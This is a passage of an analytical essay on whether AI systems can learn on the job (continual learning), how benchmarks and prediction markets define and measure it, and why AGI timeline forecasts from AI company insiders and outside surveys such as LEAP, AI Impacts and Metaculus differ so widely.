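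Models also learn too little from each example. A host might give an editor one comment per episode, and a good editor will work out from it what else the host would dislike. A single training step on that comment barely changes a model, and a thousand steps mostly teach it to repeat the comment. Patel doubts that reinforcement learning will fix this soon, because his editors improved without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their work. A commenter under his essay thought the difference was one of degree, because models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. If that is right, the gap could close without a breakthrough.

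Giving each user a separate model would also be expensive. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so a million personal copies would need a million terabytes. Companies save money by running many users' requests through one shared set of weights at the same time, which they can't do if each user's weights are different.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the number of weights that need training. It leaves a large weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction BA, the product of two much smaller matrices, so that the model uses W + BA. If W is 10,000 by 10,000, it holds 100 million weights. If B is 10,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 10,000, the correction holds 320,000, or 0.32% as many. However, such small corrections are best suited to small changes. A correction also fits only the base model it was trained on, and companies replace their base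 models every few months, so they would have to keep training new corrections.

Companies have reasons to hold back a continual learning method even if it works. A model that learned from every user would also learn from malicious ones, and its safety test results would soon be out of date because the model would keep changing. A forecast of when continual learning will work in a laboratory can therefore reasonably be earlier than one of when the public will be able to use it.

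### Learning from notes

For now, companies mostly work around frozen weights by giving the model more text as input. The simplest way is to lengthen the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Several models now accept a million tokens or more, where a token is about three-quarters of an English word. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei called in-context learning a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of human on-the-job learning, and said a million tokens could amount to days of it.

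The arithmetic roughly supports him. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. But six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so by the same crude measure a model would need a context of 20 million tokens to cover what Patel wants. Patel objected that models get worse at using their context as it grows. Amodei replied that this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. He regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, mostly of finding enough memory on the chips.

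Memory files and written skills need less room. A model can write notes at the end of one session and read them at the start of the next, or save a procedure for a type of task and load it whenever that task comes up. The policy writer Dean Ball said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his old projects before starting a new one. For instance, it might find that a dataset had needed a non-obvious cleaning step two months earlier and plan for it. He struggled to see why that wouldn't count as learning on the job.

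Patel doubts that notes can hold everything a worker learns. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next student, who has never played. He also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid improvements they had made together because its session summary left out the reasons for them.

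In the interview, Patel and Amodei disagreed about whether coding is a special case. Amodei said that lack of familiarity with a codebase wasn't a main complaint he saw about Claude Code, since the model can read the code into its context. Patel answered that a codebase is an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei thinks an AI video editor could get the same information from old episodes, audience comments and the edit history. That is plausible for a podcast, which leaves a long public record, but less so for jobs that people learn mainly through conversations nobody writes down.

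### What would count as solving it

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper introducing a large test of AI agents, has a definition that covers both approaches:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

At stage n, the system has weights θₙ and stored state sₙ, which includes memories, skills and anything else kept outside the model. An update procedure Uₙ uses new experience eₙ to produce new weights, new stored state or both. If the weights are frozen, θₙ₊₁ = θₙ and only the stored state changes. Under this definition, a system that only improves its notes can be a continual learner, as long as the updates aim to improve later work while preserving older abilities.

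Other definitions are narrower. Transformer's explainer describes learning as essentially the updating of a model's weights, which would exclude notes, however good they are. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* defines continual learning by whether a model's behaviour updates with new observations, without retraining from scratch. Shibhansh Dohare, a continual learning researcher, told Transformer that many academics apply the term to all AI systems, including robots, while people who post about AI online usually mean only language models.

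The questions that forecasters answer differ just as much. Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* requires a major conceptual advance that makes language models better at learning from context. Improvement from scaling alone doesn't count, and people must be able to use models that have the advance. Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* instead requires a model to update its weights automatically during or after sessions, with the changes building up over time. Long context, retrieval and text memory don't count. (LMArena ranks models by users' votes.) Patel's own question is whether AI can learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human does, regardless of the mechanism.

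Two hypothetical systems show how much these differ. One is a model with frozen weights that keeps such good notes that, after six months in a job, it is as useful as a human colleague who has been there equally long. The other updates its weights after every session but learns only minor preferences.

| Definition or question | Frozen model with excellent notes | Model that updates its weights but learns little |
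|---|---|---|
| *Continual Learning Exam* | Yes | Yes, if its later work improves and old skills survive |
| Manifold, breakthrough before 2027 | Only if it took a major conceptual advance | Probably not |
| Manifold, weight-based learning before 2028 | No | Yes, if the model ranks in the top ten and the feature is public |
| Patel's question | Yes, if it works for any white-collar job | No |

If the first system arrives in 2026, someone who predicted that continual learning would be solved that year could therefore be right by Patel's standard but lose a bet on the weight-based market.

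### The technical state in late 2026

Measuring whether a system has learned from experience is hard, because a strong model may do well on its tenth task without having learned anything from the first nine. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many tests supply a finished history and ask questions about it, so they check only whether the model can look things up and use them. A better test checks whether feedback improves later behaviour, compared with a matched run.

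Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system with its accumulated history and again with a fresh start on every problem. They measured the gain as

(average score with history − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without)

In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with deliberately obscure labels, and scores higher the fewer exploratory searches it makes. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Suppose an agent saves 20% of its search budget when it starts fresh each time and 40% when it keeps its history. If the maximum saving were 100%, keeping its history would have gained it 20 of a possible 80 percentage points, or 25% of the possible gain.

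The best real result was about the same, at 25.4%, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored just by keeping the whole conversation in its context. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this plain method outperforms dedicated memory systems, though their results are a little more mixed. With GPT-5.4, a memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2% and plain context 20.1%, with wide margins of error on both. Another system, ACE, gained only 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run as plain context with the same model. The agents' typical mistakes look more like bad learning than a lack of memory. They formed wrong beliefs early, kept them despite feedback, and applied old lessons where they no longer held.

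An agent's memory also has to be useful without help. *AhaBench* (September 2026) varies the experience an agent has before a fixed test. In one part, the agent solves mysteries by questioning a partner who knows the answer. Experience clearly helped some models, Qwen 3.6 Plus most of all, but every model lost much of its gain once the hints stopped.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, tested newer models on more realistic work. Professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in the same job, and an agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next. The models' weights stayed frozen, but agents could keep memories and skills as they worked. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even though it could revise and resubmit once after feedback.

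Those numbers are easy to overinterpret because they reflect both learning and ability. An agent that learned nothing and had a flat 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments, since each failure blocks the rest of the ladder, and would finish 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the ladders. That is almost exactly the best system's result. The later assignments do draw on earlier ones, so the real agent presumably carried something forward, but the headline figure doesn't measure how much. It is mainly evidence that frontier agents still often fail at long sequences of connected work.

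None of these results covers systems that change their weights. Asawa and colleagues tested only context and memory methods and hope that others will add weight-based ones. Weight-based research is moving quickly, mostly on small models. Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a network some layers that change immediately and others that hold steady. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, said it might be enough to solve continual learning but that he doubted it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Models would still depend on humans to give them neatly packaged data.

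Three reports from November 2026 show how far this work had come by the end of the year:

- **Teaching new facts.** Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech that has one language model write practice material about new events and then trains another on it. To be sure the events were new, the researchers invented them, including a Brazilian win in the 2034 World Cup. With Google's Gemma 3, Synapse answered 79% of questions correctly, against 54% for one of the best alternatives. It was sometimes worse at exact numbers, where looking them up in a database still worked better, and nobody has yet tested it on a continuous stream of real news.
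- **Editing weights directly.** The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights changed some of them itself, without ordinary training. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another, and three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves.
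- **Retraining from customer feedback.** A start-up called Trajectory sells a service that collects feedback on an open model at work and automatically retrains it, according to Inc. Russia. It has 18 employees, a $300 million valuation and customers including the legal AI company Harvey. The claim that models keep improving this way is the company's own.

Parts of the problem have working solutions, and Trajectory's product would satisfy a loose definition if it does what the company says. But no public system appears to meet Patel's standard of learning any white-collar job from ordinary experience as well as a person does. The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that weight-based learning may be closer than people commonly assume. Its argument depends on small-scale techniques still working in much larger models, and for most of them, nobody outside the companies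 knows whether they do.

### What insiders and their critics have predicted

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Dwarkesh Patel | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a human by 2032 | 50% |
| June 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | The same advance by the end of 2028 | 50% |
| Mid-2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The problem is "not as difficult as it seems" | None, and no date |
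| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | About a decade to fix AI agents' remaining problems, including this one | None |
| December 2025 | Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | Solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | "Probably" |
| February 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger | Skills and context solve it well enough, clearly so within the year | None |
| February 2026 | Dario Amodei | Solved within a year or two | "Good chance" |
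| February 2026 | Dario Amodei | AI matches a human video editor with six months on the job, within one to three years | About 50% |

The last row is the most directly comparable to Patel's forecast. Patel had used a video editor as his example in 2025, and in the interview he asked Amodei when Patel would have no reason to prefer a human editor who had worked with him for six months over an AI that had done the same. Amodei gave a 50/50 "hunch" of one to two years, "maybe more like one to three", and 95% to 99% for within ten years. His even-odds date is therefore early 2029 at the latest, about three years or more before Patel's date of 2032. The comparison is imperfect because Patel's date covers every white-collar job, and Amodei was really estimating the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", huge numbers of AI systems at the level of top scientists, which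 he thinks could do the editing among much else.

He doesn't think those systems necessarily need continual learning. He told Patel that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning may be enough, and in another interview that month he called himself a sceptic about whether continual learning is needed at all. So his "good chance" of solving it within a year or two is a forecast about a research project at his company, and his AGI date could still be right if that project fails. Patel's date depends on solving continual learning, because he thinks AI will have only modest effects on office work without it.

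Douglas's prediction is due this month, and there's no agreed way to score it. A defender could call it correct if "satisfying" describes the memory and skill files that many people already find useful, but that would be hard if it means that a model learns like an employee. Transformer reports that some people online wondered at the time whether Anthropic's researchers knew something that others in AI didn't. If they did, public results in 2026 haven't shown it. Douglas doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he stands by the forecast.

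Mowshowitz, writing from outside the companies, made almost the same prediction but said what kind of solution he expected, which makes his prediction easier to judge. The 2026 benchmarks are some evidence against it. Notes and context helped, but on *Continual Learning Bench* they achieved at most about a quarter of the possible improvement. He could fairly answer that "plenty good enough" depends on what users need, and that agents can be very useful long before they learn as well as people do.

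Karpathy's estimate of a decade covers everything that stops AI agents from working like employees, including too little intelligence and poor computer use, though people often quote it as his forecast for continual learning. Continual learning could come early in that decade. He has also said the field may be "three or four or five" big papers away from solving it, which is compatible with a date well before 2035.

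Kokotajlo gave his date in a comment under Patel's essay and said that continual learning was their only serious disagreement. He expected AI to outdo an AI company's best engineers at coding by early 2028, a milestone that *AI 2027* calls the "superhuman coder". He thought research would then speed up so much that an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. He also described an intermediate stage in *AI 2027*, in which a company retrains its model on fresh work data every week and eventually every day. The scenario has a crude version of this in early 2027 and better methods by the middle of that year.

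He has since moved his forecast for automated AI research to 2027. If he still thinks automated research would soon deliver continual learning, he should now expect continual learning earlier than the end of 2028, though he hasn't said so himself.

### Outside estimates

Ten AI safety researchers answered a 2026 survey for an online series about continual learning, though one didn't want their answers published. The named respondents worked or studied at places such as METR, Redwood Research and the University of Toronto, and none of them worked at a frontier company. The survey defined a continual learner as an agent that keeps updating during deployment, learns new abilities efficiently from those updates and doesn't catastrophically forget old ones. Two comments objected that this definition seemed to exclude a model that writes skills for itself.

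Seven people estimated the probability that such agents would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, including three who put it below 30%. Six respondents estimated the probability that the first transformative AI systems would be continual learners, where "transformative" meant able to do the work behind most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Four of the six put it above 50%. Answers to each of the survey's forecasting questions spanned 70 percentage points, so a median would not represent a shared view.

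One respondent gave a 40% probability of widespread use but would have said about 65% if working prototypes counted, even ones held back by cost, reliability or security problems. Douglas and Amodei talk about solving the problem, which sounds closer to counting prototypes, so some of the apparent gap between their estimates and this group's could disappear if they all answered the same question.

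The Manifold prices come from even fewer people. Manifold's market on a breakthrough before 2027 stood at 37% in mid-September 2025 and at 40% at the end of October, apparently with a dozen traders. These prices are over a year old and predate both Douglas's prediction and most of the research described above, so they don't show what traders think now that the deadline is weeks away.

The weight-based market on Manifold moved more, rising from 36% in December 2025, when it apparently had three traders, to 57% in May 2026. Its creator tightened the rules in between, which should have lowered the probability if nothing else had changed. But one person can have a large effect in a market this small. One trader offered to bet 10,000 units of play money against it at 50%, and total trading by May was about 18,000.

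A sister market on Manifold, *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, was at 25% in March 2026. Its rules, apparently copied from the other market, still gave the deadline as 1 January 2028, so the two questions were the same if read literally. The lower price suggests that traders relied on the title rather than the rules, though the prices are two months apart and only three people seem to have traded in the sister market.

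Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes another version, "a significant advance in continual learning". It requires a model to remember facts and skills over a long period as a human would, without the egregious memory errors that bots regularly make in a public experiment called the AI Village. When somebody suggested using a benchmark to settle it, a trader replied that nobody had specified the score required.

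Metaculus doesn't appear to have a comparable question. LEAP's experts named continual learning among AI's main limitations, which isn't a forecast of when it will be solved. The outside evidence therefore comes from seven survey answers, a podcaster's bet and a few tiny markets, all with different definitions. It shows that some informed people outside the companies expect a solution soon, while others expect one in ten or fifteen years. But it isn't enough to give an outside probability that could be compared fairly with the insiders' view, which itself comes mostly from two people at one company.

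### From continual learning to AGI

A forecaster who thinks scaling might not be enough needs some estimate of how soon researchers will find whatever is missing. For AGI by some year T,

P(AGI by T) = P(scaling is enough) × P(it gets there in time, if it is enough) + P(scaling isn't enough) × P(researchers find the missing advances in time, if it isn't)

The numbers below are invented, but each set is one that a reasonable person could hold.

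| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| It gets there in time, if enough | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Scaling isn't enough | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Missing advances found in time, if it isn't | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| AGI by T | 0.40 + 0.30 = 70% | 0.10 + 0.12 = 22% |

The 48-point gap between the two depends more on their estimates for the missing advances than on their views on scaling. Lowering only the optimist's estimate for the missing advances, from 0.6 to 0.15, would reduce the total from 70% to about 48%, while adopting only the sceptic's 0.2 for scaling would reduce it to 64%. An optimist who expects researchers to find the missing ideas soon therefore doesn't need much faith in scaling. Demis Hassabis seems to hold this position, since he thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs and still expects it fairly soon.

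Continual learning is probably only one of several missing advances, and the chance of achieving all of them by T is lower than the chance of achieving any one, unless they arrive together. If there are three, each equally likely to arrive by T and independent of the others, the sceptic's 0.15 implies about a 53% chance for each (0.53³ ≈ 0.15), and the optimist's 0.6 implies about 84%. Someone could therefore think continual learning is slightly more likely than not to be solved by T and still be sceptical about AGI.

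The sceptic's total depends heavily on the assumption that the three advances arrive independently. On Kokotajlo's view, automated research would speed up work on all of them at once, so they would tend to arrive together. In the extreme case, where either all three arrive by T or none do, a 53% chance for each is also a 53% chance for all three. The sceptic's total then rises from 22% to about 52%, even though continual learning looks no easier than before.

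## How far apart the AGI dates are on comparable questions

Forecasters currently give dates from 2027 to 2098 for something like human-level AI. The 2098 date comes from an AI Impacts survey whose respondents gave 2042 when the question was worded differently. The effect of wording can therefore be larger than most disagreements between insiders and outsiders.

AI Impacts ran that survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, according to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site. The forecasts by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark come from a May 2026 report by The Decoder. The Metaculus dates are from its question list in late July.

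| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same assumption |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
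| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | Huge numbers of AI systems at the level of top scientists | About 50% within one to three years |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Probably in three to five years |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a chat-based Turing test, two exam-style tests and an Atari game | August 2028 |
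| Cybernews, 103 researchers | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained human | Median answer: in three to five years |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "General" AI: passes a long, adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on knowledge and coding tests | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 2042 |
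| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2098 |

Sam Altman isn't in the table because his best-known claim, that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, didn't include a date. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising LEAP's first results on his technology blog, wrote that industry leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Clark's two probabilities are enough to estimate his median. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, he puts 30 percentage points on 2028 alone, and his total would reach 50% around August 2028. Shane Legg's 65% for AGI by 2028 implies a median at least as early.

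Some of the spread exists because people answered at different times. Hassabis's estimate is nearly two years old, and AI Impacts' respondents answered when reasoning models had just appeared. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of about 2030 for a Superhuman AI Researcher until November, according to thezvi. So about three years of the gap between Lifland and LEAP's spring survey comes from news that LEAP's panelists hadn't seen.

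### The November forecasts

METR's report on Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's dates more than anything else did. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone sped up progress by about 1.7 times (roughly 2^0.8).

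They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

- Extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, on an exponential curve, gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the growth of AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing what to try next, gives July or September 2027.
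- Taking the project's existing model and keeping only the runs in which AI has sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027.

The February date looks the most fragile. Before METR's report, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. The date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of runs. It is later if those runs must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026. Because a speed-up that large then seems to have happened, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. Lifland and colleagues think the model was wrong but couldn't reach a strong conclusion about why.

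Outsiders can't check the measurement because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's estimate also relies on scores from well-specified tests, which may overstate progress on messier work.

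Ramez Naam makes that objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He and the AI Futures Project are therefore partly describing different companies, and both could be right about the ones they studied. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the updates go in the right direction but still puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

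### Two dates from one survey

AI Impacts' survey is much larger than any of these exercises. The organisation emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, including the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It got 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate doesn't show which way the sample leans. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey think it probably underrepresents people at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises the opposite worry, that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about AI. Most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which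 is somewhat reassuring, but the people who responded could still hold different views from those in the same group who didn't.

The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2098. Full automation of labour means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Taken literally, these dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, yet researchers put it 56 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) also reported a gap of 75 years in the 2016 survey, and the gap was 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

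Grace and colleagues wrote after the 2023 survey that they didn't know the cause, but they listed some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference seems too small to explain much. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and an 85% chance by 2098 if science continues. The possibility of disruption alone would lower her 2098 figure to 50% only if she gave about a 41% chance to a disruption that stops full automation for the rest of the century (0.85 × 0.59 ≈ 0.50), and few researchers are likely to think that such a disruption is so probable.

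Survey respondents also had to think about particular occupations before answering about all of them. This could easily make their dates later, because full automation has to wait for the occupation that is hardest to automate, and thinking about real jobs makes it easier to imagine such a job. The effect would have to be large, though, because in 2016 researchers expected AI to outperform surgeons by 2053 but did not expect all jobs to be automated until more than 80 years later.

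Respondents may also have understood the questions differently from how AI Impacts meant them. The word "occupations" may suggest physical work, such as plumbing, while "tasks" suggests computer work. Some respondents may have answered when society would replace all its workers, although the question asked only when that would be feasible. For example, a parent might want a human nursery teacher however good the machines are. Many busy respondents could easily have read the question that way, but nobody has shown that they did.

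If many of them did read the question as one about adoption, 2042 is the better date to compare with insiders' predictions, which are mostly about what AI will be able to do. But if the HLMI respondents failed to think of the hardest tasks, 2042 is too early. People quote the HLMI date far more often, though the survey gives no strong reason to prefer it.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

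The HLMI date also depends on whether the survey asks for a year or for a probability. In 2023, asking for a year gave a 50% date of about 2040, while asking for a probability gave about 2057. The published date of 2047 lies in between because AI Impacts combined the answers to both versions.

LEAP asked its panelists for a year. If they respond to wording as AI Impacts' respondents did, asking for probabilities would have produced an even later date than 2050. This wording effect therefore can't explain why LEAP's dates are so much later than the insiders'.

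Turning survey answers into a date also takes some judgment. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so analysts have to choose what kind of curve to fit to them (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

The choice of curve can matter a lot when the 50% point lies beyond the years a person was thinking about. Take an invented respondent who gives 10% within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. One candidate curve assumes a constant chance each year that the event happens if it hasn't already:

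F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.0108t)

It matches all three answers to within a percentage point and reaches 50% after 64 years. A lognormal curve, which has a longer tail, fits them equally well but reaches 50% after 73 years. Nothing the respondent said favours either curve. The choice of curve probably affects the date for full automation of labour, which is over 70 years away, more than it affects the date for HLMI.

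### LEAP's AGI question

LEAP put its AGI question to panelists between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

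The skill requirement is demanding. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but was only an average translator would fail. The cost ceiling is looser. AI could cost $300 for work that a person does for $60 and still qualify, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than people. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post defines the milestone differently, as the first year a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

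Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that AGI exists. Then they gave the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median expert's answers were 80% for the first part, and 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the years with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance in the second. Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives the overall chance:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
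|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives about 2057. The 50% date may be a year or so earlier, since the probability added each year seems to fall over time. The overall chance rises 20 points in the 11 years to 2050, then takes 15 years to rise another 20. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. If the superforecasters' curve has the same shape as the experts', their overall median is around 2054.

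These conversions treat the medians as if they were one person's answers, which they may not be. Here is an invented panel with the same medians as LEAP's experts:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the medians gives a 40% chance by 2050, but the median panelist's overall chance is 50%. Multiplying medians could also overstate the chance. Determining the error would require the individual answers, so 2057 is best read as "probably the 2050s".

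Some LEAP experts probably have AGI dates close to the insiders'. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. But the most optimistic quarter gave about 81% and the least optimistic quarter about 30%.

### The "rapid progress" figure

LEAP's 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 is a forecast of how panelists will vote in December 2030, when they will choose whether a slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matches reality. It therefore can't be used as an outside probability to compare with the insiders' predictions.

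If an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, the vote share would equal a probability. But she might reasonably have answered 0% if she thought she was supposed to give the most likely result.

Nobody can measure "rapid progress" objectively, so asking about a future vote has the advantage of giving the institute something it can score and pay for. If the future panel were nearly unanimous and everyone reported an average, the vote share would be close to a probability. But the institute couldn't assume this, especially since some people read the scenarios so differently that they thought the slow one had already happened.

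The scenarios also didn't cover every outcome. Even the slow one included AI that could do half of the freelance software jobs that take less than eight hours. Somebody who expected progress to stall completely had to choose "slow", and somebody who expected superintelligence had to choose "rapid". So even a true probability would have been the chance that the rapid scenario was the closest match of the three, not the chance that it would happen as written.

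The institute corrected its wording in November 2025, but Wladawsky-Berger was still repeating the original "23% chance" in December. We can't tell from the corrected figure whether the experts' real probability is higher or lower.

LEAP's AGI question avoids this mistake. It also relies on a future vote, but panelists give the probability that more than half the panel will agree, which is a proper yes-or-no event. Their answers still depend on how they expect opinion about AI to change, as well as on how they expect AI itself to progress. For example, a panelist could expect AGI to arrive in 2035 but also expect her colleagues to deny it for years afterward.

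### Matching the definitions

The closest match for LEAP's AGI question is the AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. This milestone requires more skill than LEAP's, which should make it come later. But LEAP's question also includes a cost ceiling, commercial release and a majority vote, which should delay LEAP's milestone.

Lifland and colleagues give their milestone a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. LEAP's medians imply only 20% by 2039, which is 2% or 3% before 2028 if spread evenly over the years from 2026. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas LEAP's figure allows for one. But even if a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would certainly prevent the milestone before 2028, their range would still be about 18% to 33%, several times LEAP's figure. Adding five years for companies to release the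 system cheaply and for a majority of panelists to accept it as AGI would move a 50% date of about 2028 to 2033, more than 20 years before 2057.

One question almost entirely avoids the definitional problem. LEAP asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's benchmark. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. In May, METR estimated a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the horizon kept doubling at either rate from there, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2026, roughly two to four years before the LEAP dates.

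The experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown. They forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April, which means doubling about every seven months. Reaching 8 hours by mid-2030 would then take only one doubling about every three years. Many of them may think the trend is about to hit a limit, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. Either way, a gap of a few years between forecasts on an ordinary benchmark could grow to decades on AGI.

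Among the insiders' forecasts, Amodei's is the most useful for comparison because it has both a probability and a deadline. His 50% date is early 2029 at the latest.

| Outside forecast | 50% date | Years after Amodei's | Main differences in the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | 2032 | About 4 | Needs robotics, but not skill in every occupation |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2042 | 13 | Includes physical tasks and must be cheaper than people |
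| LEAP experts, AGI | About 2057 | 28 | Lower skill requirement, but has a cost ceiling and needs a majority vote |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | 2098 | 69 | Includes physical jobs, and some people may have read it as adoption |

Stricter definitions don't reliably produce later dates. HLMI covers physical work and has to cost less than human labour, so in those respects it is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI, yet its date is about 15 years earlier. Differences in the respondents, the wording and how the organisers combined answers must outweigh the differences in definition, so it is risky to adjust any of these dates by a fixed number of years for a harder or easier milestone.

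Matching definitions therefore removes little of the gap between Amodei and LEAP's experts. Allowing several years for cost, release and recognition still leaves about 20 to 25 years. Amodei and Metaculus are only about four years apart, which differences in definition could fully explain. The remaining gap between Amodei and the AI Impacts respondents could be about a decade or more than half a century, depending on whether their answers about tasks or about occupations better reflect their views.

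## Why lab insiders and outside forecasters disagree

Amodei's 50% date is about four years earlier than the one on Metaculus and about 28 years earlier than the one implied by LEAP's experts. Question wording explains some of the spread between forecasts. Other proposed explanations are that insiders know things outsiders don't, that people who already expect short timelines join AI companies, that companies profit when others expect short timelines, and that the two groups have different models of how AI progress works. All of these could be partly true, but outsiders have good reason to move toward the insiders' dates if the gap reflects better information, and not if it reflects commercial incentives.

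### Private information

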